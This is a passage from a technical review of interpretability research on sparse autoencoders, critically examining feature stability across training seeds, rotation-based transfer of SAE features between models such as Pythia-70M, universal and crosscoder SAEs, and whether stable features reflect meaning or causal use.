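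Brzozowski and Chung attribute the greater stability to a constraint that reduces the encoder's freedom. However, the constraint removes only one degree of freedom from an encoder direction with 2,304 entries. Part of the gain may come from having fewer dead features, which lower the average. Comparing only the active features of both methods would help separate the two effects.

*Aligned Training* also repeats the claim that archetypal SAEs are stable because their training runs share an initialization, but it relies on *Ablating Archetypes* for evidence. Since the same two researchers wrote both papers and offer a competing method, an independent replication would be valuable. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text activations but left them out of their comparison because they could not get competitive reconstruction.

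Gerasimov and colleagues pool features from several trained SAEs, remove near-duplicates (cosine similarity of at least 0.7), and keep the 16,384 features that recur most often. They then train the resulting SAE briefly, on about two million tokens. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough to exclude most unstable features.

High recurrence is unsurprising here because the procedure selects for it. The selection barely reduced EV, which is more informative. During the final training, some of the selected features moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that less stable directions can still help with reconstruction. The method also requires training several SAEs first, and its success does not show that a single run could match both its stability and its EV.

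## Transferring sparse autoencoder features between models

Working out what the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) respond to takes a lot of effort. If an SAE trained on one model also worked on a second model, the feature labels might carry over. But two separately trained models generally don't share a coordinate system, so the second model's activations need to be rotated into the first model's coordinates before the SAE can encode them.

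### Why the SAE fails without a rotation

Most of these experiments use the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The layers do this through weight matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix to compensate leaves the model's output almost unchanged. Normalization layers complicate this slightly, but one can absorb their scaling factors into the neighboring weights.

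Suppose a concept lies along (1, 0) in model A and along (0, 1) in model B. An SAE feature that detects the concept in A computes the dot product with (1, 0), which is zero for the concept in B. The same feature may respond to an unrelated concept that lies along (1, 0) in B. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its randomly rotated copy typically has a magnitude of only $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$.

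The SAE still produces a reconstruction, which is often worse than none. Explained variance (EV) is

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat x\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar x\|^2},$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of the activation $x$ and $\bar x$ is the mean activation. If the reconstruction has the right mean and the right variance but is unrelated to $x$, the two variances add up in the numerator and EV is −1. An unrelated reconstruction with twice the variance gives −2.

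### The transfer procedure

To apply model A's SAE to model B:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations at the same layer, with one row per token.
2. Divide the documents into a fitting set and a test set.
3. Center both fitting tables and compute the Procrustes rotation $R$ that takes B's table closest to A's.
4. For each test activation of model B, subtract B's mean, apply $R$, and add A's mean. The SAE's biases were trained around A's mean, so leaving it out would shift every feature's input.
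5. Apply A's SAE without retraining it.
6. Compute EV on the test set, and correlate each feature's activations on the two models across the same tokens.

Rotating the dictionary gives the same result as rotating the activations. If $w$ and $e$ are a feature's encoder and decoder directions in model A, written as columns, then $Rw$ and $Re$ are its directions in model B. Rotating the dictionary is more convenient for changing B's behavior, because $Re$ can be added directly to B's activations.

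### McCann's experiments

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies this idea to two kinds of transformer. One is a toy model with about 104,000 parameters, two layers and 64 dimensions. It reads sequences of three types of brackets and outputs the current token, the nesting depth, and whether the sequence is still valid. The other is Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers and 512 dimensions, for which EleutherAI has published nine training runs with different seeds.

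McCann trained the toy model in two groups of five seeds. The seeds in one group shared frozen input and output weights, while those in the other were fully independent, as the Pythia runs are. The SAEs used ReLU activations and an L1 penalty, and most had eight features per dimension, which is 4,096 features for Pythia.

| Measure, range over sites | Toy, shared input and output | Toy, independent | Pythia-70M |
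|---|---|---|---|
| EV without rotation | negative | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| EV after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Feature correlation without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | not reported | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Feature correlation after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | not reported | 0.25 to 0.44 |

On Pythia, EV without rotation was negative at every site from the third layer onward. Applying one rotation per pair of models raised it to at least 0.85 everywhere. This improvement is large and consistent, but it does not establish either of McCann's conclusions, that the models learn the same features up to a rotation and that this rotation is uniformly random.

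### What the recovered EV measures

On the toy model, McCann also tested Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The noise had an EV of 0.94 to 0.98, nearly as high as the rotated activations. These values make sense only if the SAE was reconstructing the noise itself, because independent noise used to predict the activations would have an EV of −1. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's forum summary, describes the result as noise reconstructing the activations better than another seed's model does, which can't be literally right.

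The SAE can therefore reconstruct an input well when the input has little more than the right mean and covariance. A rotation can produce these without matching individual tokens. For example, an analyst could rotate model B's principal components onto model A's in order of variance, without using the fact that both models read the same text. If the two models' variances are similar, the covariances then match, and the noise result suggests that EV would be high on the toy model.

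EV also doesn't measure whether the rotation aligns the two models' activations for the same token. It compares the SAE's output with model B's rotated activation, not with model A's activation for that token. EV could still be high if the rotation placed B's activations for legal text where A has its activations for recipes.

High explained variance does not uniquely determine the features, even within one model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that a linear autoencoder with an orthonormal decoder has the same rotational freedom as factor analysis, so rotating its features leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A linear probe on all the coordinates can undo the rotation, but a probe restricted to a few generally cannot.

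An SAE's sparsity penalty should rule out most such rotations, but only if the code is sparse. A ReLU SAE can reconstruct any vector perfectly with two features per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative values. McCann's SAEs had at least four times that many features. They clearly did not learn this solution, since it would have worked on unrotated activations too. But the preprint does not report how many features were active per token, so it is hard to tell how far the SAEs were from it.

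McCann does not report the noise test for Pythia. Shuffling the pairing of tokens before fitting $R$ and recomputing EV would also help. If the shuffled fit gave nearly the same EV, the original result would mostly reflect the covariances.

### What was held out

McCann fitted each rotation on "a single batch of activations" and describes no separate test set. For Pythia, McCann used the same 256 sequences of 256 tokens to fit the rotation and to train and evaluate the SAEs.

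Overfitting the rotation is probably a minor problem here. If the fit used all 65,536 tokens, unrelated white features would correlate at only about $0.85\sqrt{512/65536} = 0.08$ after rotation. The chance level is somewhat higher because neighboring tokens are not independent, and it would be much higher if the rotation was fit on a batch that was only a small part of the sample.

The SAEs' small training set is a bigger concern. Each SAE has about 4.2 million encoder and decoder weights but was trained on only 65,536 tokens. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs on the same size of Pythia model with about 200 million activations, and four of the six public pairs of SAEs in that study had a budget of 8.2 billion tokens. McCann's SAEs may therefore contain many features specific to a few documents. Testing on new documents could lower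 EV both in the source model and after transfer.

### How well individual features transfer

The per-feature correlations are better evidence about features than EV because they compare the two models token by token. McCann applied one SAE to both models' activations, so feature 7 is the same feature for both, and the features don't need matching.

On Pythia, the average correlation after rotation was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the site. At 0.44, a feature's activation in one model explains 19% of the variance in its activation in the other. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from 8% or less before rotation to between 15% and 51% after. So the rotation recovers real correspondence, but most features don't transfer well at most sites.

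McCann understates the difference that remains after the rotation by calling it small and second-order. McCann attributes it partly to input and output weights, but those weights are not shared in Pythia, and the toy models with shared weights also fell well short of their own ceiling of 0.96 to 1.00.

High EV and low feature correlations can easily occur together. Suppose the rotated activations of model B equal those of model A plus an unrelated error with 10% of A's total variance, spread evenly over 512 directions. Each direction then contains an error of about 0.02% of the total variance. This hardly affects a feature computed from a direction with 2% of the variance, but a feature computed from a direction with 0.005% would correlate at only about 0.45 between the models. Many of the specific concepts people hope to find with SAEs are rare and account for little variance.

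Thresholds can reduce the correlations further. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, Li found that removing a single feature at one layer changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in the code. A small error in the rotated activations could have a similar effect. But McCann used ReLU SAEs, whose activations change smoothly around zero. In Li's one ReLU pair, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change, so thresholds probably don't explain most of McCann's low correlations. Correlating the encoder scores before the ReLU as well would show how much thresholds lower the correlations.

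Other studies test transfer on individual inputs or features. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models that were each trained on a single language. For a sentence in one language, it finds the nearest vector in the other language's model. This vector belonged to the correct translation 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after a single Procrustes rotation. Unlike EV, this score would be very low if the rotation matched the overall distribution but mixed up the sentences.

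The same study found that affine maps between the monolingual models left a mean squared error of 0.439, compared with 0.689 for rotations, although rotations were better at finding translations. The best map therefore depends on its use. McCann's procedure considers only orthogonal maps, so it cannot show that the best map between seeds is "not merely affine but *orthogonal*", as McCann states.

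*Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language*, a 2026 forum post, examines the transfer of individual features using activation verbalizers, which are models that describe an activation vector in words. The experiment mapped decoder directions from a Qwen model into a Gemma model's activation space and used Gemma's verbalizer to describe them. The resulting descriptions were more similar to those from Qwen's own verbalizer for the same features than to descriptions of other features. The mapped directions scored 0.21 higher than random directions on the post's similarity score. Random directions are a useful baseline because a verbalizer may produce a plausible description for any vector.

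### Whether the rotation is random

McCann argues that the fitted rotations are Haar-random, meaning that they have no preferred direction. One piece of evidence is the distance between $R$ and the identity matrix. It averaged 31.99 on Pythia, and a Haar-random rotation would typically give $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32$. But

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((R - I)^\top (R - I)\big) = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

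so the distance depends only on the trace of $R$, the sum of its diagonal entries. Any orthogonal matrix with a trace of zero has a distance of exactly 32, including one that just swaps neighboring columns in pairs.

If ten of the 512 axes stayed in place and the rest turned at random, the trace would be about 10 and the distance about 31.7. The middle 80% of McCann's values lie between 31.94 and 32.03, so very few axes can have stayed in place.

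A small difference in distance can also mean a large difference in the trace. McCann says that the distances for the independent toy models, 10.80 to 11.25, match the random value of 11.31 to within 5%. But a distance of 10.80 means a trace of 5.7, and the trace of a Haar-random rotation has a standard deviation of 1, so the toy rotations at some sites are clearly not Haar-random. This is possibly because the toy model encodes position with six fixed values that are the same for every seed. If these occupy the same six coordinates in each run, those axes would tend to stay in place and contribute up to 6 to the trace.

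The eigenvalues of $R$ provide a second piece of evidence. Because $R$ is orthogonal, they lie on the unit circle, and their angles show how far $R$ turns different planes. Haar-random rotations have angles spread almost evenly around the circle. McCann compared the angles from 56 fitted rotations with those from simulated Haar-random ones using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.0027 for all rotations together and at most 0.0104 for any single one, with p-values of about 1.

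The angle test rules out structures that the trace misses. For example, a matrix that swaps columns in pairs has angles of only 0 and 180 degrees, which the test would detect. But a matrix that moves every column one place to the right, and the last column to the first place, would pass both tests without being random, because its trace is zero and its 512 angles are evenly spaced. McCann therefore also measured the distance from $R$ to the nearest reordering of the columns. It was 29.6, about what one would expect for a random rotation, so the models do not simply have the same coordinates in a different order.

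The p-values of 1 are weaker evidence than they appear because the test assumes independent angles. The eigenvalues of a random rotation repel each other, so they are spaced much more evenly than independent points. With 512 independent angles, the gap would have to exceed about 0.06 to be significant at the 5% level, so a rotation could deviate several times more than McCann's did and still pass. Testing each rotation separately, as McCann also does, does not solve this because the eigenvalues within a single matrix are dependent. A better test would compare the observed gaps with those from many simulated Haar-random rotations.

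The preprint also reports that the average cosine of the angles, 0.0006, matches the Haar prediction to four decimal places. The exact Haar value is zero, but the prediction was simulated using 5,120 angles from ten matrices. The average cosine in a simulation of that size would typically differ from zero by about 0.0006, so the match appears to be a coincidence.

A matrix's eigenvalues don't determine which directions it turns. All of these tests would therefore pass even if every pair of models were related by the same rotation, as long as that rotation looked like a typical Haar draw. Testing for preferred directions would require examining the eigenvectors or checking whether particular axes of one model tend to land near particular axes of another.

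A random-looking $R$ is not evidence of shared features. If the two tables contain unrelated white Gaussian noise, $B^\top A$ has no preferred direction and the fitted rotation is exactly Haar-random. In real activations, the fit in low-variance directions mostly reflects noise, and these directions contribute as much to the trace and eigenvalues of $R$ as the important ones.

Training also gives a reason to expect that the rotation between models is not entirely random. Initial weights usually have no preferred direction, but AdamW, the optimizer McCann used for the toy model, rescales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares how well language models align in their original axes and after an optimal rotation. One rotation fitted jointly to 16 feature tasks performed within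 0.015 of a separate rotation for each. A rotation helps, but the paper calls the original axes partially canonical. If axes carry over between models even in part, the rotation between them is not uniformly random.

### Decoder cosines that are too high

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each model and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. On Pythia, at least 99% of features at the intermediate layers had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93.

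These numbers conflict with the claim of a random rotation. If the activation spaces are randomly rotated relative to each other, so are the directions that the SAEs learn from them. The best match for a given direction among 4,096 random ones in 512 dimensions has a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 4096}{512}} = 0.18,$$

and slightly less in practice. Practically no feature should reach 0.5.

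The cosines are also higher than those between SAEs trained on the same model, which need no rotation. It would be strange if SAEs trained on different models agreed more closely. EleutherAI compared two SAEs with about 32,000 features on one layer of Pythia-160M and found that only 53% of features were shared, using a threshold of 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Song and colleagues reached an average cosine of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on a single language model.

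McCann proposes that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated coordinate system. This describes the results but doesn't explain them. Each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations, so if those activations are rotated, useful decoder directions should be rotated too.

A shared starting dictionary would explain the results better. As with SAEs on a single model, decoder directions that start out the same can still match after training. If training turned each model's directions by about 16 degrees, independently of the other's, the average cosine between them would still be $\cos^2 16^\circ = 0.92$. A short training run on a small sample might well move the directions no further. Features that never activate would hardly move and would match almost perfectly. A large random dictionary can reconstruct almost any activation if the encoder chooses suitable coefficients,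 so the encoders would have to adapt to each model. This matches the pattern that McCann found.

A shared initialization remains a hypothesis. Neither the preprint nor the forum post states how the SAEs were initialized or addresses the conflict with the random rotation. McCann has released the code, so anyone can run it to check.

A shared initialization could not have inflated the other results, the EV after rotation and the feature correlations, because both come from applying one SAE to two models. It would only remove the main example behind McCann's warning that high decoder cosines can hide a failure to transfer. The warning would still be sensible, since the decoder shows what a feature adds to the reconstruction and not when it activates.

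### Steering vectors and checkpoints

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior. The abstract of McCann's preprint says that a fitted rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the experiments apply them without one. On Pythia, three vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the output of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's output. One of the forum post's predictions for future work is that steering will work better after rotation.

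McCann calls the Pythia results "inverted" transfer. They are measured with KL divergence, which shows how much the output probabilities change. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish an opposite effect from an unrelated one. Under a random rotation, we would expect an unrelated effect, because the original vector is almost perpendicular to the correct one.

McCann also compared two checkpoints of one Pythia run, after 3,000 and 143,000 training steps, at a single layer. An SAE had an EV of 0.907 on its own checkpoint, −0.86 when applied to the other, and 0.73 when applied to the other after rotation. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, so its diagonal entries average 0.72. Much of the coordinate system therefore persists within a run, but not between seeds. McCann considers this the most doubtful part of the work because it uses only one pair of checkpoints.

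According to the forum post, the rotation account would be false if a rotation failed to improve EV for a pair of models with at least 10 billion parameters. This test is easy to pass because the rotation is fitted to make the activations similar, and matching only the means and the largest directions of variance should already improve a negative EV. A stricter prediction would be that most features correlate above some fixed value on new documents.

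### One SAE for several models

Instead of transferring an SAE, researchers can train one on several models at once. If they simply pool the activations, the SAE may learn a separate feature for the same concept in each model. Suppose a concept lies along (1, 0) in model A and along (0, 1) in model B. The SAE can learn both directions as features, one active only for A and the other only for B. Rotating B's activations first, so that (0, 1) maps to (1, 0), lets one feature represent the concept in both models.

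Váradi and Kmetty (2026) rotate the activations of independently trained BERT models, an older type of language model, before training a joint SAE on them. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) had already used Procrustes to align BERT models that were each trained on one language, and tested the alignment by looking up word translations. After rotation, the embeddings of words that BERT stores as a single unit did slightly better than fastText, a standard set of word vectors. Maystre and colleagues hypothesize that models for different types of input, such as images and text, would train better if their representations were aligned from the start.

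A joint SAE with one encoder and one decoder puts a lot of weight on the rotation. Where the rotation fits badly, the SAE may again learn separate features for each model, and it's then unclear whether the models really differ or the alignment is poor. Three comparisons would help to separate these explanations:

- a joint SAE trained without a rotation, which shows how many features the models would share anyway;
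- a joint SAE trained after a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs of inputs, which matches the large directions of variance but not the individual inputs;
- separate SAEs for each model, matched after training.

The analyst should correlate each feature's activations on the two models across new inputs. Counting the features that are active for both models is not enough, because a feature can activate on different tokens in each.

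Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the rotation altogether. They train an SAE that takes the activations of any one of several vision models and reconstructs the activations of all of them. If $x_i$ is the activation of model $i$ for an image, $E_i$ its encoder and $D_j$ the decoder for model $j$, the reconstruction error has the form

$$\sum_{i,\,j} \big\|x_j - D_j\,\sigma(E_i x_i)\big\|^2,$$

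leaving out the biases. The function $\sigma$ makes the code sparse. The code has the same meaning for every model, because the code from one model has to be good enough to reconstruct the others.

A rotation is a special case of this design. If model B's activations are exactly $Qx_A$, then $E_B = E_A Q^\top$ and $D_B = QD_A$ give both models the same code. The universal SAE can also handle both linear relations that are not orthogonal and models of different widths. Thasarathan and colleagues use it for vision models that differ in architecture and training data, so there is little reason to expect a pure rotation. They find shared concepts, from colors and textures to parts and whole objects. *SPARC* extends the common code to models with different types of input, such as DINO, which processes images, and CLIP, which was trained on images with captions.

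The extra freedom makes it easier for training to produce agreement between the models. For two models with 512 dimensions and a code of 4,096 features, the second model's encoder alone has about 2.1 million weights, 16 times as many adjustable parameters as a rotation. Training also rewards the SAE for finding a common code, so shared features are partly a product of the training objective. This is true of any joint SAE, but one that uses a fixed rotation has fewer parameters with which to force a match.

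The cross-model error is a better test than the EV that McCann reports. It compares the reconstruction with model B's activation for the same image, so it is low only if A's code contains the right information about that image. On held-out images, it shows how much of B's activations the common code can predict from A's. It doesn't show that SAEs trained separately on the two models would learn the same features. Testing this would require training an SAE on each model alone, from independent starting dictionaries, and checking which of the universal features reappear in both.

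## What a stable factor shows about meaning

Researchers look for factors that recur because they hope those factors mean something. "Meaning" can refer to four different claims about a factor, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It recurs | Runs with independent starts contain a match more often than a baseline does |
| People can describe it | Someone who has seen examples can pick out new ones |
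| It corresponds to something in the data | The description predicts the factor's values on labeled inputs that played no part in writing it |
| The model uses it | Changing the factor changes the output as the description predicts, and more than a random change of the same size does |

None of these claims implies the next. A factor can recur in every run and still respond to a mixture of trees, brickwork and red cars with no clear summary. A factor whose highest values all occur on photographs of trees may respond to green texture rather than to trees. Its values on photographs of lawns and bare trees would show whether "tree factor" is the wrong label.

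Even a factor that tracks trees may have no effect on the output. In Li and Ni's CIFAR-100 networks, the output layer $W$ turns 512 factors into 100 scores, so there are at least 412 perpendicular directions $v$ with $Wv = 0$. A factor along one of these directions could track trees perfectly in every run, and removing it would not change any prediction.

### Whether any axis is special

There is a general argument against interpreting single factors, even stable ones. A model with rotational freedom works equally well with any set of axes. A label such as "tree factor" describes one axis, so it depends on which set of axes someone looked at. Aligning many runs does not remove this dependence, because the aligned runs can still all be rotated together.

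The premise can hold exactly in modern language models. Many use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, and rotation doesn't change this number. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix to match therefore leaves the transformer's output unchanged.

This shows only that the model's outputs don't single out any axes. Sparsity, the architecture, the optimizer or a variable outside the model might still do so.

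The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favors axes along which activations are sparse. If the activations really are sparse in those directions, this is a good reason to prefer the SAE's axes. But because the preference comes from the training objective, it supports the claim that these axes describe the activations efficiently, not yet a claim about how the model computes.

Non-linearities such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons changes what the layer computes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows how strongly this can affect stability. A transcoder is like an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The paper compares transcoders trained with different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and counts a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions have a close match. Most of the shared features corresponded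 to the model's own neurons. Even a dictionary of a million features contained only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the 20,480 neurons in the original model after accounting for sign.

The neuron axes are special to this model, but a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Stability here mostly identifies the units that the architecture provides. Both transcoders also imitate the same trained network, so their agreement doesn't show that another training run of Gemma would produce the same neurons.

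The optimizer can favor some axes even if the loss does not. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies models in which the loss depends on two weight tables, $U$ and $V$, only through the product $UV^\top$. Replacing them with $UQ$ and $VQ$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, leaves the loss unchanged. Under gradient descent, a run that starts from the rotated tables remains a rotated copy of the original run. The Adam optimizer breaks this symmetry because it rescales each weight's update separately.

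Suppose the gradient for one row of $U$ is (3, 1). Adam's first step changes both entries by the same amount, so it moves the row along the line through (1, 1). If we first rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.4, 2.8), and Adam again moves the row along the line through (1, 1), which is the line through (1, 0) in the original coordinates. The two runs start with the same loss and outputs, but after one step they are different models.

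Singh also trained transformers that differed at the start only by a rotation inside their attention layers. When trained with Adam, the models separated at the first step. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights, which determine where each token attends, differed by 56% in relative Frobenius distance.

How much the axes matter depends on the model. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), a small GPT-2 trained significantly worse with Adam after a random rotation of its parameters. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotation hardly affected a ResNet-50. Li and Ni used gradient descent with momentum, which is unaffected by rotation, so their optimizer did not favor particular axes. Even Adam works the same way when coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, so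 it cannot determine which position a factor takes.

A direction that an outside variable fixes avoids the problem altogether. Let $y$ be the share of each photograph that trees cover, and let $w$ be the least-squares weights that predict it from the factors $Z$. If the factors become $ZQ$, the weights become $Q^\top w$, and the predictions stay the same:

$$ZQ\,Q^\top w = Zw.$$

The analyst can fit $w$ separately in each run and compare the predictions on new photographs, without aligning anything. However, this method finds only variables that someone thought to measure, and a model may contain information about trees without using it.

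### Concepts spread over several axes

A concept may not lie along a single axis, even in a model that favors some axes. In a distributed code, each concept affects many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. A concept can also need several dimensions. For example, a model might store wind direction, an angle $\theta$, as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle. Neither coordinate alone represents wind direction, and any rotated pair of coordinates would work equally well.

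An SAE might cover this circle with three features 120 degrees apart, including one that points north. Another run might learn three features halfway between those, including one that points south. The best cosine between the runs is then $\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$, so no feature reaches the usual matching threshold of 0.7. An analyst could correctly label the north-pointing feature "northerly wind" in the first run and the south-pointing feature "southerly wind" in the second, and both SAEs would represent the wind equally well.

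With six features per run, a feature is at most 30 degrees from its nearest match, so the cosine is at least 0.87 and every feature counts as stable. Only the number of pieces into which the SAE divides the wind has changed. For such concepts, it is better to label the whole plane and compare the planes with principal angles. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues, who argue that a multidimensional concept can have several valid sets of SAE features.

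### Describable features in random networks

Factors can recur because the runs share data or architecture, even when the factors have sensible descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatically generated descriptions of the SAE features scored about as well as those for trained models. One likely reason is that the text has structure. A random network still gives each word its own activations, so a feature can respond to one word and be easy to describe.

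Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and fixed either the SAE's feature directions or its activation patterns at random values. The results were close to those of fully trained SAEs.

| Test | Partly random SAE | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
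| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore score well on description, correspondence and even some causal tests without having learned the right features.

Stability can expose some of these failures, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in a random GPT-2 than in a trained one. In the trained model, stable features more often concerned phrases, grammar or broader topics, while unstable features more often concerned word fragments and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified features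 as stable or unstable with an accuracy of 0.88.

### Stability and known biology in Boltz-1

Proteins allow a more direct test of correspondence, because biologists have already labeled many of their parts. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied SAEs with 2,048 features trained on Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. They defined a feature's stability as the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and that of its matched feature in another SAE, averaged over two SAEs trained with different seeds.

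For each of 35 known concepts, the feature that recovered the concept best was selected in each of 21 layers. Recovery was measured with the F1 score, which is high only if the feature is active on most examples of the concept and on little else. Across the 735 selections, stability correlated with recovery at 0.51, though the type of concept explains much of this correlation.

| Type of concept | Average F1 | Share of features that recur in both other seeds |
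|---|---|---|
| Identity of the amino acid | 0.84 | 56% |
| Local shape, such as a helix | 0.67 | 16% |
| Annotations in the SwissProt database | 0.21 | 15% |

Amino-acid features are both easy to recover and stable, which raises the overall correlation between the two. Within each feature type, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19. So if two features both seem to represent the same biological function, their stability is weak evidence of which one represents it better.

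To test whether a feature had a recognizable pattern, Jedryszek and Crook showed a language model five short protein segments, four of which the feature had selected, and asked it to find the other one. A feature passed if the model succeeded at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Of 141 features, 17 passed. Seventeen features also met a stability threshold of 0.5, but only nine of these passed the test. Stability was still useful, since 53% of the stable features passed, compared with 6.5% of the others.

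Residue precision, the share of a feature's active positions that contain its most common amino acid, is a simpler signal than stability and needs only one SAE. It did at least as well at finding the features that passed. Ranking features by residue precision gave an average precision of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for stability. A residue precision cut-off of 0.5 selected 25 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed.

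The test helps explain this result, because the language model mostly compared amino acids. A simple rule that used only the amino acids at the marked positions was right 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than the language model's 34.3%. When the odd segment had the same main amino acid as the others, the language model did no better than guessing. Jedryszek and Crook also thought of residue precision only after examining these 141 features, and they chose the range of activation frequencies after an earlier design found no effect. The comparison needs repeating on new features and with a test that depends less on amino-acid identity.

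Five of the most specific biological features were unstable, with stability scores from 0.21 to 0.41, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have discarded them. Four responded to zinc-binding sites in proteins, and one to the histidine in the HRD motif, a sequence of three amino acids found in kinase enzymes. Yet the histidines that activated the HRD feature were 114 times as likely to belong to the motif as histidines in general. In proteins with the motif, the feature was active on that histidine and nowhere else.

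These features may be unstable because they are rare. The HRD feature was active on only nine of the 23 motifs in a sample of 196,175 amino acids. Learning such a feature hardly reduces the reconstruction error, so whether an SAE learns it may depend on the seed. Or each SAE may divide the same subspace differently. To test this, Jedryszek and Crook compared the spaces spanned by groups of similarly active features. The overlap averaged 0.13 for the five features and 0.36 for amino-acid features, so they found no evidence of a shared subspace. Five features are too few to rule one out, and another way of grouping them might give a different result.

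For all 18 amino acids with more than one precise detector, the detector that covered the largest share of that amino acid was stable. These detectors correspond to something real in the input, but SAEs can find hundreds of amino-acid features even in a protein language model with shuffled weights. The detectors' recurrence is therefore weak evidence of what Boltz-1 learned about biology. The study also did not test whether Boltz-1 uses any of the features, stable or not.

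### Whether the model uses a stable feature

The usual way to test whether a model uses a feature is ablation, which sets the feature's activation to zero and measures the change in the output. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) calls this change the feature's indirect effect. Removing almost anything large enough will disturb a model, so the test needs a control that removes something random of the same size.

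Fujisawa and Kondo ran such a test in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, using a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on two models at once. Each crosscoder feature has one decoder direction for each model. If one direction is long and the other is close to zero, the feature appears to be specific to one model. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned for mathematics with reinforcement learning, and looked for features that might explain the difference in behavior.

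The model-specific features recurred across seeds, but in 100 paired ablations, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of the random control.

Two further comparisons used the original Qwen3-4B on both sides. When both sides had identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders learned any model-specific features. When each side had a different half of the data, they learned 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the comparison with the fine-tuned model, and these features were about as stable. Because the models were identical, the features must have reflected the difference between the two halves of the data.

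This is strong evidence that stability cannot validate a model-specific feature. The ablation result is narrower, since 100 comparisons can miss a small effect and the study covers only one pair of models. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues) reports features from another type of crosscoder that do affect how Qwen2.5-3B calls external tools. The crosscoder's design may also matter. A report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on interpretability, found that model-specific features became easier to interpret when the crosscoder included a few shared features with a weaker sparsity penalty.

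McCann's toy transformers also had highly similar features across seeds without the same causal structure. At two late sites, at least 98% of SAE features matched a feature from another seed with a cosine above 0.5, though a shared starting dictionary may have inflated this number. Predictions about the effects of individual components did not transfer between seeds, with correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7.

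In GPT-2, stability is still related to how much the model uses a feature, since removing stable features did more harm than removing unstable ones. But Gerasimov and colleagues removed many features at once, so the result doesn't show what any one feature does.

### Searching for a subspace by its causal role

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for causal effects from the start instead of testing factors that someone has already found. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Their first example is a tiny network that computes "$p$ and $q$". It rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees,

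$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. The answer is correct for all four combinations of 0 and 1.

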